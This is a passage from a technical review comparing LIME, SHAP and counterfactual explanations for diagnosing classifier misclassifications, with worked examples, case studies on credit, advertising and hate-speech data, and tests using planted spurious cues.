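The three methods give different numbers even for the linear detector with the score 2*x₁* + *x₂* − 3, which has no interactions. This detector misclassifies the harmless connection (2, 1) because its score of 2 is above the threshold of 0. LIME recovers the detector's coefficients, 2 and 1, if it fits its linear model directly to the feature values. SHAP gives 4 and 1 if both features average zero in the background data. The smallest correction under plain squared distance is (−0.8, −0.4), a ratio of 2 to 1.

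LIME and the correction agree because both depend on how steeply the score rises with each feature. SHAP multiplies that slope by how far each value is from its background average, which gives 2 × 2 for *x₁* and 1 × 1 for *x₂*. If *x₁* averaged 2 in the background data, its SHAP weight would be zero, although lowering it by one unit would still clear the alarm.

The agreement between LIME and the correction also depends on the settings. If changes to *x₁* are penalized four times as heavily, the correction becomes (−0.5, −1), but LIME's weights stay the same. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that LIME's weights for a linear model are the slopes multiplied by a scaling factor. With LIME's default ranges, this factor can differ between features, so the ratio of the weights may not be 2 to 1.

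With a linear score, a developer can work out corrections from the weights. The score is 2 too high, so LIME's weights imply lowering *x₁* by 1 or *x₂* by 2. SHAP's weights show how much the score would change if a feature took its average value. It would fall by 4 for *x₁*, which is enough, and by 1 for *x₂*, which is not. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (Leben, 2023) makes a similar point about the classic FICO credit score, a linear model from which people can derive both the importance of each factor and the effect of changing it. Leben adds that for complex models, methods that produce one kind of explanation do not always produce the other.

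### Three business case studies

Fernández-Loría and colleagues also compared SHAP with counterfactual explanations on real data. They computed the counterfactuals by replacing features with reference values, usually averages. The explanations therefore show which features to change, but not the smallest change that would be enough.

The first study used 71,938 loans from the platform Lending Club, all with 13% annual interest and a three-year term. The researchers trained a logistic regression model on 70% of the loans to predict default from 12 features. A simulated lender then refused credit to applicants in the remaining 30% whose predicted probability of default was above 23%. The researchers used SHAP to explain the decision for four refused loans, and it ranked the loan amount first every time. One of these loans had six counterfactual explanations and another had 15, but the only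 explanation the two loans had in common was that the loan amount was too large.

The researchers then let only the loan amount and the applicant's income vary for the loan with 15 explanations. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and changing either one was enough for approval. When they lowered the lender's threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant had to change both, but both weights were still 0.5. The result in the constructed example therefore also occurs in a model trained on real loans.

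The counterfactuals in this study also need careful reading. All the loans had the same interest rate and term, so the loan amount determines the monthly instalment, and an explanation that changes the amount but not the instalment describes a loan that could not exist. Two of the six explanations for the first loan are practically duplicates, since they differ only in whether they change the upper or the lower end of the applicant's credit score range. The explanations also depend on the reference values. When the researchers replaced each feature with the value expected for similar approved applicants, the loan amount disappeared from the explanations, and low income alone was enough to explain each of the four refusals.

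The second study used the Facebook Likes of 587,745 people in the United States, covering 10,822 pages. The researchers trained a logistic regression model to find users over 50, and an imaginary firm sent advertisements to the 1% with the highest predicted probability, which meant anyone above 41.1%. This group included a 34-year-old, misclassified with a predicted probability of 42%.

This user had liked 64 pages. The researchers ran SHAP five times with 4,100 samples each, and only Paul McCartney's page was among the three highest-weighted pages every time. The top three became stable with eight times as many samples, which took 21 seconds per run instead of 3. The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and showed that removing any one of five pages would have changed the classification: Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley, Neil Young, Leonard Cohen or the blog Brain Pickings. It is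 not very surprising that so many pages would each have been enough, since the user's score was less than one percentage point above the threshold.

For 500 targeted users, the five SHAP runs took about an hour in total, whereas finding one counterfactual for each user took 15 seconds. The researchers could also make the search prefer well-known pages. For one user, this changed the first explanation from two pages with 1,353 and 2,248 Likes to four more popular ones, including Pink Floyd with 43,045, which made the explanation longer but easier to recognise.

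Both of these studies used logistic regression, whose log-odds are linear. SHAP's weights for the log-odds can therefore be computed without sampling, and each weight is the drop in log-odds from setting that feature to its reference value. Setting several features to their reference values changes the decision exactly when their weights add up to at least the distance from the threshold, so a developer could have worked out the counterfactual explanations from these weights. The ambiguity and the unstable rankings came from explaining the decision instead of the score.

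The third study used nonlinear models, so it does not have this limitation. Its data came from a veterans' organisation, which had supplied records of its donation appeals for a 1998 competition. The researchers trained one model to predict the probability that a household would donate and another to predict the amount, then multiplied the two predictions to get each household's expected donation. A simulated system sent letters to the 5% of households with the highest expected donations.

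For one selected household, the two models had only one feature in common among their five highest SHAP weights, so neither list explained the selection. All six counterfactual explanations that the researchers found included the household's average past donation, even though this feature had a negative SHAP weight in the model for the amount. The feature for whether the household included a male veteran had one of the highest weights but appeared in none of the six. The mismatch may come partly from SHAP's averaging over the orders in which features are added, and partly from using SHAP here to explain the two predictions separately rather than the decision itself.

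The case studies show that the conflicts in the constructed examples can occur with real data, but the detailed comparisons cover only four loans, one Facebook user and one household, too few to show how common the conflicts are. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also did not test whether people understood one kind of explanation better than the other.

### What the weights add

Feature attributions include information that a counterfactual omits, especially how strongly each feature affected the score. The only correction of the false alarm does not include A₃, so a developer relying on it would not learn that removing A₃ lowers the score from 22 to 2. This matters if the score has other uses, such as deciding which alerts an analyst sees first.

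Attributions also include features that favoured the true class. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) explains that the size of a SHAP weight shows a feature's importance and its sign shows which class it supports. For a false alarm, negative weights can show that the detector used some evidence that the connection was harmless, but that other features outweighed it. A counterfactual may leave this evidence out, because it generally shows only what to change.

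However, the sign depends on the comparison. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) invent a loan example in which a feature counts in the applicant's favour compared with the whole training set, but against the applicant compared with similar people who got a loan. The sign also doesn't show whether to raise or lower the feature's value. In another of their examples, two inputs have similar SHAP weights, but one needs a lower value of a given feature and the other needs a higher one. They therefore add an arrow for each feature that points towards its average value among nearby counterfactuals.

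Attributions can also cover every feature, while a counterfactual shows only one way to correct the error. Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, trained a small decision tree that used three of five features. SHAP gave those three a weight in every explanation and always gave the other two zero. LIME gave weights to all five, including small ones for the two unused features. The counterfactuals changed two of the used features in only 44% of cases each and the third in 20%, so someone who read a single counterfactual could easily have missed a feature that the tree relied on.

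Showing every counterfactual would avoid such omissions, but the number of counterfactuals can grow exponentially with the number of features. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest ranking them by relevance to the reader and showing only the highest-ranked, which keeps the explanation short but omits the rest.

### Weighting the changes within a correction

A correction that changes several features does not show how much each change contributes. Meulemeester and colleagues measure this with CounterShapley values, which are Shapley values for the change in score between a misclassified input and its corrected version. The calculation uses only the changed features, so three changes require eight combinations however many features the classifier has.

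The smallest correction of the linear example lowers the score by 2. The change to *x₁* accounts for 1.6 of this and the change to *x₂* for 0.4, because *x₁* changes by twice as much and each unit of *x₁* has twice the effect.

Meulemeester and colleagues write that SHAP cannot compare a pair of inputs because it starts from the average prediction. This is true with SHAP's usual background data, but Counterfactual SHAP with the corrected input as its only background record gives exactly the CounterShapley values with the opposite sign. CounterShapley is therefore best understood as SHAP with a particular reference point rather than as a different way of dividing credit among features.

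A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, was applied to data on Taiwanese companies from 1999 to 2009. It classified one company as healthy, but the company went bankrupt. The minimum-modification counterfactual corrected this error by changing three features. Slower growth in total assets accounted for more than half of the change in score, which makes sense for a company in trouble. The other two changes were a higher gross profit relative to sales and a higher net value per share, both of which normally suggest a healthy company.

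Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that high profits and share values combined with slow asset growth might indicate speculative gains that will not last, or that the model might have learned a spurious pattern. The weights can't show which is true, but they give the developer a specific combination to look for in the training data. Without the weights, the developer would know the three changes but not that one of them had most of the effect.

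A change with a small or negative CounterShapley value can still be necessary. In a test on wine quality data, one change lowered the score for the target class on average, but the decision did not switch without it. Conversely, in a counterfactual for income data, a change of occupation contributed to the score but was not needed for the new decision. Meulemeester and colleagues reveal such cases by plotting the score for every combination of changes alongside the threshold.

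Weights of this kind can also help shorten a correction. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) describes a method that starts with counterfactuals from any source, computes Shapley values relative to them, and keeps a limited number of changes, favouring those with large weights. On four datasets, it achieved the full effect of the original counterfactuals with 26% to 45% of the changes. Ordinary SHAP weights, computed against the training data, never achieved the full effect. Neither did weights based on counterfactuals paired with the inputs at random, so the choice of reference point for each input matters as well. The paper measured the effect over groups of inputs, so a developer still has to run a shortened correction through the classifier before relying on it for a particular error.

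## Whether highly weighted features are necessary or sufficient for the wrong decision

When LIME or SHAP ranks a feature highest, a developer may conclude that the feature is necessary for the error, meaning that changing it would correct the decision, or that it is sufficient, meaning that it would cause the same error whatever values the other features had.

A feature can be sufficient for the wrong decision without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. In the three-feature false alarm with a threshold of 1, A₁ alone keeps the alarm on, so it is fully sufficient, but removing it does not clear the alarm because A₂ is still present. A₃, which LIME and SHAP both rank first, is neither necessary nor sufficient. Removing it leaves the alarm on, and if the other two features take random values, the alarm is no more likely with A₃ than without it. At a threshold of 15, removing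 any one feature clears the alarm, but no feature keeps it on alone.

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues take both concepts from the theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of particular events. A feature value is an actual cause of a decision if changing it would alter the decision under at least some values of the other features. For a but-for cause, the other features must keep their actual values. A₁ is an actual cause of the false alarm, because it is decisive whenever A₂ is absent, but only A₁ and A₂ together are a but-for cause. An ideal explanation would be necessary and sufficient in every situation. Real classifiers rarely allow one, so Mothilal and colleagues measure degrees:

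- necessity = probability that the decision changes when only this feature changes
- sufficiency = probability that the decision stays the same when this feature keeps its value and the others change

Both probabilities depend on which other inputs the developer considers possible.

### A rule with two features

Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a rule that assigns an input to class 1 if

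0.45*x₁* + 0.1*x₂* ≥ 0.5

where both features lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the input (1, 1), with a score of 0.55, really belongs to class 0. Lowering *x₁* by 0.12 corrects the error, and so does lowering *x₂* to 0.49, so each feature is a but-for cause. The first two rows of the table assume that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The others are scores from the paper, and the last two give the share of counterfactuals in which each feature changed.

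| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, training data as background | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| SHAP, median values as background | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Change frequency, DiCE | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Change frequency, Wachter and colleagues' method | 1.0 | 0.975 |

Mothilal and colleagues associate counterfactuals with necessity, and LIME and SHAP with sufficiency, but SHAP weights depend on both. SHAP credits a feature added first with its sufficiency minus the share of all inputs that receive the decision anyway, and a feature added last with its necessity. With two features, the SHAP weight is the average of these two amounts. For *x₁*, that is (0.50 − 0.03 + 0.89)/2 = 0.68, close to the 0.69 in the table. With 20 features, a feature is added first or last in only a tenth of the orders, so its weight mostly reflects its effect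 in combination with some of the others.

SHAP gives *x₂* no weight when the background is a single record of median values, although lowering *x₂* alone would correct the error. The median of each feature is about 0.5. With *x₁* at 1 and *x₂* at 0.5, the rule computes exactly 0.5, just enough for class 1, so *x₂* seems to add nothing. If the background value of *x₂* were 0.49, both features would get a weight of 0.5. Mothilal and colleagues used median values in all their tests on real data, because Kernel SHAP is slow with a large background dataset, and they acknowledge that this can put SHAP at a disadvantage.

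The change frequencies have a different weakness. They count a tiny change the same as a large one, so *x₂* scores almost as high as *x₁*.

### Tests on income and credit data

To measure necessity on real data, Mothilal and colleagues let a counterfactual search change only one feature and requested between one and eight counterfactuals per input. Necessity is the fraction of requested counterfactuals that the search found, counting only distinct ones that changed the decision. To measure sufficiency, they fixed that feature, let the search change all the others, and subtracted the resulting fraction from the fraction found when every feature could change.

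These measures can differ greatly from the probabilities. In the two-feature rule, keeping *x₁* at 1 preserves the decision for half of the possible values of *x₂*. But a search only has to find one value that changes the decision, such as 0.49, so it would measure the sufficiency of *x₁* as zero. For the same reason, searching for a single counterfactual can overstate necessity, while searching for several can understate it. A feature with two categories has only one alternative value, so changing it alone can produce at most one of eight distinct counterfactuals.

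The researchers trained classifiers on three datasets. Adult-Income contains 1994 census records, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. LendingClub contains loans from 2007 to 2011, used to predict repayment. Both have eight features. German-Credit concerns credit risk and has 20 features. For 200 random test inputs from each dataset, the researchers tested the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest.

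In German-Credit, none of the top features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. When the search could change all the features except the top three, it almost always found a counterfactual. Adult-Income showed a similar but weaker pattern. In LendingClub, the company's own loan grade was the dominant feature, and LIME ranked it first for 98% of the inputs. Changing LIME's top feature alone almost always produced one counterfactual, but the success rate fell quickly when the researchers asked for more than one.

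The comparison with the remaining features sets one feature against 17 in German-Credit and against five in the other datasets. A search that can change 17 features has far more ways to alter a decision, so even a perfect ranking would probably have produced a similar result. Comparing individual features is more informative. Necessity generally fell with rank, as it should, and the main exception was LIME's second-ranked feature in Adult-Income, usually education. Letting the search change all three top features together increased necessity, but not to 100% when the researchers asked for more than one counterfactual.

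*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) uses a fairer design to test the reasons that language models state for their decisions. It compares the first two or three features a model cites with the same number of uncited features, chosen for the highest measured necessity or sufficiency. Applied to LIME or SHAP, this design would show whether the ranking had missed more important features, and the comparison would be fair because both sets would have the same number of features to change.

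Sufficiency was close to zero in Adult-Income and German-Credit, because the search nearly always found a way to change the decision even with a top feature fixed. In LendingClub, sufficiency for the loan grade stayed below 20% with DiCE. It was higher with Wachter and colleagues' method, mainly because that search often failed to find several distinct counterfactuals, and the measure counts such failures as sufficiency. The near-zero results show that no single feature guaranteed the decision, but not how often the decision would have stayed the same under ordinary variation in the other features.

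Mothilal and colleagues also ranked features by how often they changed in DiCE's counterfactuals. On the German-Credit dataset, the correlation between these scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25, and it became negative as the number of counterfactuals grew. For 98% of the inputs, DiCE's two most important features were the number of existing credits and the number of people the applicant had to support. LIME ranked these features 13th and 18th on average. Part of the disagreement comes from DiCE's diversity term, which pushes the search toward changing more features.

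These results all come from random test inputs. The paper does not separate correct decisions from errors, so it does not show whether highly weighted features are more or less necessary when the classifier is wrong.

### Hospital admissions

The researchers repeated the tests on a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. Of its 222 features, 13 come from triage (the initial assessment of how urgent a case is), nine are demographic, and 200 record whether the patient has a particular complaint. DiCE's change frequencies ranked the triage features first, LIME ranked the complaints first, and SHAP ranked the demographic features first. An analyst who saw only LIME's ranking might conclude that demographic details hardly mattered.

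Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about 26% of the patients, the third-ranked feature was the severity level assigned by the triage nurse, and changing that level alone can change the prediction. For these patients, a developer who examined LIME's features in order would have started with less decisive ones.

LIME and SHAP had almost no correlation on this dataset, but the choice of background data probably explains some of this. If fewer than half of patients have a complaint, its median, which is the background value, is 0. SHAP then gives the complaint no weight for patients without it, because their value equals the background value. LIME can still give it a weight, and DiCE can add it to change the prediction. SHAP did give many complaints weights close to zero. LIME and SHAP might have agreed more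 with a varied background dataset.

### When SHAP and change frequency agree

Counterfactual searches often change features that play no part in the new decision, and measuring importance by change frequency gives these features weight too. Albini, Sharma and colleagues examined this problem in 2023 by comparing change frequency with Counterfactual SHAP, which Albini, Long and colleagues introduced in 2021. Counterfactual SHAP can use real records as background data, such as the 100 nearest inputs with a different decision.

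Albini, Sharma and colleagues prove that Counterfactual SHAP and change frequency give identical results under three conditions:

- SHAP explains the decision, counted as 1 or 0, instead of the score. The weights then add up to 1, because the decision is 1 for the original input and 0 for every counterfactual.
- The frequencies are normalised. If a counterfactual changes *c* features, each gets 1/*c*, and the final value is the average over all counterfactuals.
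- Every counterfactual is maximally sparse, which means that undoing any of its changes, alone or with others, restores the original decision. These are the irreducible sets of changes that Fernández-Loría and colleagues use as explanations.

The proof starts from a maximally sparse counterfactual and restores the original feature values one at a time. The first of the changed features to be restored brings back the wrong decision, so it gets all the credit. Across all possible orders, each of the *c* changed features comes first equally often, so each gets 1/*c*. The result also holds for other ways of dividing credit that treat these features equally, such as Banzhaf values rescaled to add up to 1.

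When the counterfactual is not maximally sparse, normalised change frequency and counterfactual SHAP can differ widely. Suppose a detector raises an alarm if *x₁* is present and either *x₂* is present or *x₃* and *x₄* both are. A harmless connection has six features, all equal to 1, and the search returns a counterfactual that sets the first five to 0. Normalised change frequency gives each of these five 1/5, even *x₅*, which the detector ignores. Counterfactual SHAP gives them 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0.

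These weights come from the 24 orders in which the first four features can return to 1. *x₃* turns the alarm back on in the two orders where *x₁* and *x₄* have already returned and *x₂* has not. Likewise, *x₄* turns it back on in the two orders where *x₁* and *x₃* have already returned and *x₂* has not. *x₂* turns it back on in six orders and *x₁* in the remaining 14.

Albini, Sharma and colleagues describe *x₁* as necessary for the correction and list two maximally sparse corrections, one that changes *x₁* and *x₂* and one that changes *x₁*, *x₃* and *x₄*. This does not match the rule they print, because changing *x₁* alone already clears the alarm. It matches a mirrored rule with "and" and "or" exchanged, which has the same SHAP weights:

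| The alarm goes off if | SHAP, x₁ to x₄ | Maximally sparse corrections | Responsibility, x₁ to x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and (x₂ or (x₃ and x₄)) | 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 | x₁ alone; x₂ and x₃; x₂ and x₄ | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| x₁ or (x₂ and (x₃ or x₄)) | 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 | x₁ and x₂; x₁, x₃ and x₄ | 1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3 |

A SHAP weight of 7/12 for *x₁* doesn't show whether *x₁* is necessary or sufficient for the alarm, even with a counterfactual as background. The weight is the same under the printed rule, where *x₁* is necessary but not sufficient, and under the mirrored rule, where it is sufficient but not necessary.

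The last column shows the degree of responsibility, which does distinguish the rules. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) uses this measure. It equals 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other features that have to change before the given feature becomes decisive. A value of 1 means that changing the feature alone changes the decision.

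Using the maximally sparse corrections as background data makes the two methods agree, but the weights are not necessarily easier to interpret. With the three corrections for the printed rule, both methods give weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. This makes *x₁* and *x₂* look equally important, although only *x₁* can correct the error alone. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) also questions dividing credit equally. It splits the path from the input to the counterfactual into small steps and treats each step as a separate participant, so two features need not get equal shares of their interaction.

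Albini, Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of these conditions on 1,000 inputs, using data on income, personal loans and home equity credit. Normalising the frequencies hardly changed the order of the features, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Making the counterfactuals maximally sparse changed it much more, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.77 for change frequency and 0.43 to 0.84 for the SHAP variants. This was a hard test for change frequency because the counterfactuals were real records, which are likely to differ from the input in many irrelevant ways. A developer who wants to count changes should still remove the unnecessary ones first.

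*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) proposes searching for a small set of features that is both sufficient and necessary, instead of scoring features individually. In the three-feature false alarm, A₁ is enough to keep the alarm on, and removing A₁ and A₂ clears it, so A₁ and A₂ form the smallest set with both properties. However, the paper counts a set as necessary if removing it brings the model's output close to its average. If a classifier has a low threshold, an average score might still trigger the alarm, so a developer should apply the definition to the decision instead of the score.

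### Drilling for oil and gas

Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, measured necessity and sufficiency without a counterfactual search. They trained four classifiers to predict from seismic and geological ratings whether a drilling prospect contains oil or gas. For necessity, they varied one feature of a prospect and recorded how often the prediction changed. For sufficiency, they copied a feature's value from one prospect into others with the opposite prediction and recorded how often those predictions switched. Both measures are closer to the original probabilities of necessity and sufficiency than a search's success rate is.

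SHAP's rankings matched sufficiency well for all four classifiers, but the match with necessity was less consistent. For two of the classifiers, the second-ranked feature was more necessary than the first, whether LIME or SHAP produced the ranking. These two cases are not independent, because one classifier was naive Bayes and the other combined three classifiers by vote, with naive Bayes holding five of the seven votes.

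The study also provides less evidence about individual predictions than it seems to. The researchers calculated each feature's average necessity and sufficiency over the dataset, then averaged these values for the features that appeared at each rank. A feature that was decisive for one prospect but not for most others would therefore get a low score, even where LIME or SHAP had correctly ranked it first. With all features included, each classifier misclassified about 26 of the 101 test prospects (73% to 75% accuracy), but the researchers did not analyse these errors separately.

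### Measuring errors alone

For a misclassified input, a feature's necessity would measure how often changing that feature alone leads to the true class. With more than two classes, a change that leads to another wrong class would not count. If necessity is high, changing the feature can correct this error without changing any others. A feature with high sufficiency would produce the same wrong decision in many other inputs.

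A sufficiency test on a harmless connection misclassified as an attack should vary the other features only among values that keep the connection harmless. If the changes turn it into a real attack, "attack" becomes the correct answer and is no longer evidence about the original error.

In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) took a similar precaution with hate speech classifiers. To measure a word's sufficiency, they kept it and replaced other parts of the sentence with text from a language model they had trained on inoffensive writing. If the classifier still detected hate speech, the word itself was probably responsible. They tested six classifiers, some trained to detect hate speech and others abusive language in general.

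They calculated the scores on hateful sentences that the classifiers had labelled correctly, then checked whether the scores predicted errors on harmless sentences about the same groups. The table shows four of the twelve combinations of classifier and word. Each classifier is named after its training data.

| Classifier | Word | SHAP | LIME | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
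| Founta, abuse | Muslims | 0.39 | 0.042 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.37 | −0.032 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Founta, hate | women | 0.36 | 0.018 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Davidson, hate | Muslims | 0.89 | −0.002 | 0.74 | 78% |

The first three rows have almost the same SHAP weight but very different error rates. Sufficiency tracks those error rates much better. LIME gives the word in the last row a weight of almost zero, although the classifier flagged 78% of harmless sentences that mention Muslims. Across all twelve combinations, high SHAP weights often accompanied high error rates, so SHAP gave some information but was less reliable than sufficiency. The study covered only two words and six classifiers, which is too few to establish how general this is.

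The classifier with the lowest necessity scores for the group's name also flagged 72% of insults aimed at individuals and 37% of those aimed at objects, neither of which counts as hate speech in the test. The classifier with the highest scores flagged none. However, the first had learned to detect abuse in general, so it may have learned from its training data to flag insults to individuals.

Both measures also depend on how close the input is to the decision boundary. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) found that image classifiers were less confident about the images they misclassified. If errors lie closer to the boundary, small changes to many different features will correct them. Necessity will then tend to be higher, and sufficiency lower, than for correct decisions, whatever caused the errors. A developer can control for this by comparing each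 error with correctly classified inputs that have similar scores.

Studies of images also disagree about whether errors depend on more or fewer features. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, found that the smallest set of pixels sufficient for the classifier's decision was larger for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* reports that sufficient sets were smaller for misclassified images for the classifiers it tested, where each set had to keep the confidence above a chosen level. The size of a sufficient set is therefore not a reliable sign that a decision is wrong.

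## Tracing an error to its cause

After explaining a misclassification, a developer still has to decide what to repair, and that depends on the cause. If someone mislabelled the monitoring check in the test data, the detector needs no repair. If the detector learned to associate the "private" service with attacks, it needs different training data. If the records lack the information that distinguishes monitoring from attacks, retraining on the same features will not help.

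### Six causes and what the explanations show

| Cause | Smallest correction | LIME or SHAP | What the developer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spurious cue, which predicts the class in the training data but has no real connection with it | Changes the cue, sometimes nothing else | Large weight on the cue, if the input contains it | Whether the cue really has nothing to do with the class |
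| A wrong label on the test case | Makes a right answer wrong | Large weights on sensible features | What the right label is |
| Wrong labels in the training data | Changes features that the mislabelled examples share | Large weights on the same features | Which training examples are wrong |
| Missing information | Changes some recorded feature | Weights for recorded features only | Which unrecorded fact separates the classes |
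| An input between two classes | Usually small | Evidence for both classes | Whether people can tell the classes apart here |
| Data unlike the training data | Unpredictable | Unpredictable, and often unremarkable | How far the input is from the training data |

Several causes can produce the same explanation. Suppose the smallest correction for the monitoring check replaces the "private" service with another, and SHAP gives the service the largest weight. The service may be a spurious cue, but both explanations would look the same if someone had labelled hundreds of harmless "private" connections as attacks, or if nearly all "private" connections really are attacks and this one is a rare exception. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to look at the training records that use this service.

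Missing information is harder to detect, because both kinds of explanation cover only the features that the classifier receives. Suppose an attacker's connections are as short and frequent as the monitoring program's, and the only way to distinguish them is the company's monitoring schedule, which is not in the records. Two connections with identical features get the same score, so the detector has to misclassify one of them. The counterfactual search still finds a correction, such as a longer duration, and SHAP still divides the score among the features, but neither result shows that the error is unavoidable with these features. A developer would learn more by searching the data for records with the same features but different labels.

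If the test label is wrong, the supposed correction is an adversarial example, unless the change also alters the true class.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts causes of error by whether the defect arises in the training data, the model, or the input at the time of use. The model category includes causes unrelated to any data, such as faulty code that resets some of the trained weights.

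### Tests with planted defects

Researchers who plant a defect know what an explanation should reveal. Adebayo and colleagues used this approach in 2020 to test 15 attribution methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned to use the background.

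Researchers compared each method's maps with an ideal map that puts all the weight on the background. Their measure of visual similarity is 1 for identical images and practically 0 for random ones. LIME scored 0.59 and Kernel SHAP 0.58. They then repeated the comparison with the ideal map weighted by the method's own attribution for the background without an animal. This time all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, with LIME at 0.88 and Kernel SHAP at 0.78.

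The second comparison is easier to pass because it partly compares a method with itself. Two gradient-based methods scored below 0.08 in the first comparison but 0.89 and 0.98 in the second. Both comparisons support the conclusion that the LIME and Kernel SHAP maps highlighted the planted background. However, people who saw maps from other methods in the study did not reliably reject the faulty network. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) later repeated the planted-cue test with other methods and found a combination of two gradient-based methods the most promising.

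The result for wrong training labels was much less encouraging. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. They then compared maps of the same training image from two networks, one trained with its correct label and the other with the wrong one. Similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all methods, so a developer would see much the same map either way.

Part of this similarity may be harmless. The network's training accuracy was 93.2%, so it may have classified many of the mislabelled images correctly despite their labels. Some of the maps, including the plain gradient map, also show absolute values, which hide whether a region counts for or against a class. The test also covers only the mislabelled images, not the later errors they cause. To trace those errors, a developer needs a method that links a prediction to training examples, such as Koh and Liang's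 influence functions, which Adebayo and colleagues found promising in early tests.

The third defect was input unlike the training data. The researchers used pictures of clothing to compare the maps from a network trained on clothing with those from networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on a large collection of photographs. For LIME, the similarity was 0.46, 0.72 and 0.50 respectively, so some of the maps looked fairly alike. But the pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated, at −0.01, 0.18 and 0.005. A developer who judges a map by eye could therefore miss that the network was not trained on anything like the input. Comparing the rankings would reveal this, but only to someone who also had a network trained on the right data.

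### Cues that nobody suspects

In the bird and dog test, the researchers knew to look at the background, but a developer often does not know where to look. *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis from X-rays but relies on a tag that the hospital adds to the image.

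The study tested four attribution methods that use the network's internal gradients: the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. It did not test LIME or SHAP. It also covered influence functions and TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user defines through example images.

The researchers planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. To check whether a network relied on a cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the images switched to the cue's class, they classed the network as reliant on the cue. They classed a network as normal if each cue caused fewer than 10% to switch. This check is a counterfactual test and gives a clear answer, but developers can run it only for cues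 they have already thought of.

The table shows the similarity scores for the hospital tag across the three datasets.

| Comparison | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant network, image with the tag, compared with a map that marks only the tag | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Normal network, image with the tag, compared with the same map | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |
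| Reliant and normal networks, image without the tag | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |

The first two rows show that the methods highlighted the tag almost as much in a network that ignored it as in one that relied on it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. LIME and SHAP should be less prone to this false alarm because they measure how the output changes when the tag disappears. Covering a tag that the network ignores should hardly change the output, unless the covered patch itself affects it. The study did not test this.

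The last row simulates a developer who does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the problem. This conclusion is sound because a developer normally has only one of the two networks, so cannot compare their maps, and a map cannot mark a tag that is not in the image. The scores for three of the methods do not support it well, however. They fall between 0.2 and 0.4, which the paper describes as weak similarity, so the maps of the reliant and normal networks did differ.

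A spurious cue, such as a tag that appears in images of one class, can cause two kinds of misclassification. The network may assign an image to the wrong class because the image contains that class's tag, or because it lacks the tag of its true class. In the second case, LIME has no tag to cover up, whereas a minimum-modification explanation could add the missing one. The difference is smaller with tabular data because SHAP can give weight to an absent feature if the background records contain it.

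None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, so it could highlight the background without showing whether the colour, texture or blur mattered. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and gave fewer false positives, but it also missed the blur.

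Later work looks for unsuspected cues by comparing many explanations. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises earlier studies for examining images one at a time without statistical tests. Its method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests whether the rankings differ between models. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, cut out the sound segments that explain a classifier's decisions, have AI models describe them in words, and extract the concepts that recur. Reviewing the resulting list is far easier than guessing the cue in advance, but a person still has to decide which concepts are spurious.

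### Four errors in medical-device reports

A small study shows how attributions work on errors that nobody planted. Luschi, Nesi and Iadanza (2023), in *Evidence-based clinical engineering*, trained a language model to find incidents involving health information technology, such as software faults, among medical-device reports from a US Food and Drug Administration database. On 741 test reports, the classifier made four apparent errors, all reports that it linked to information technology but that were labelled as unrelated. The researchers ran LIME on each.

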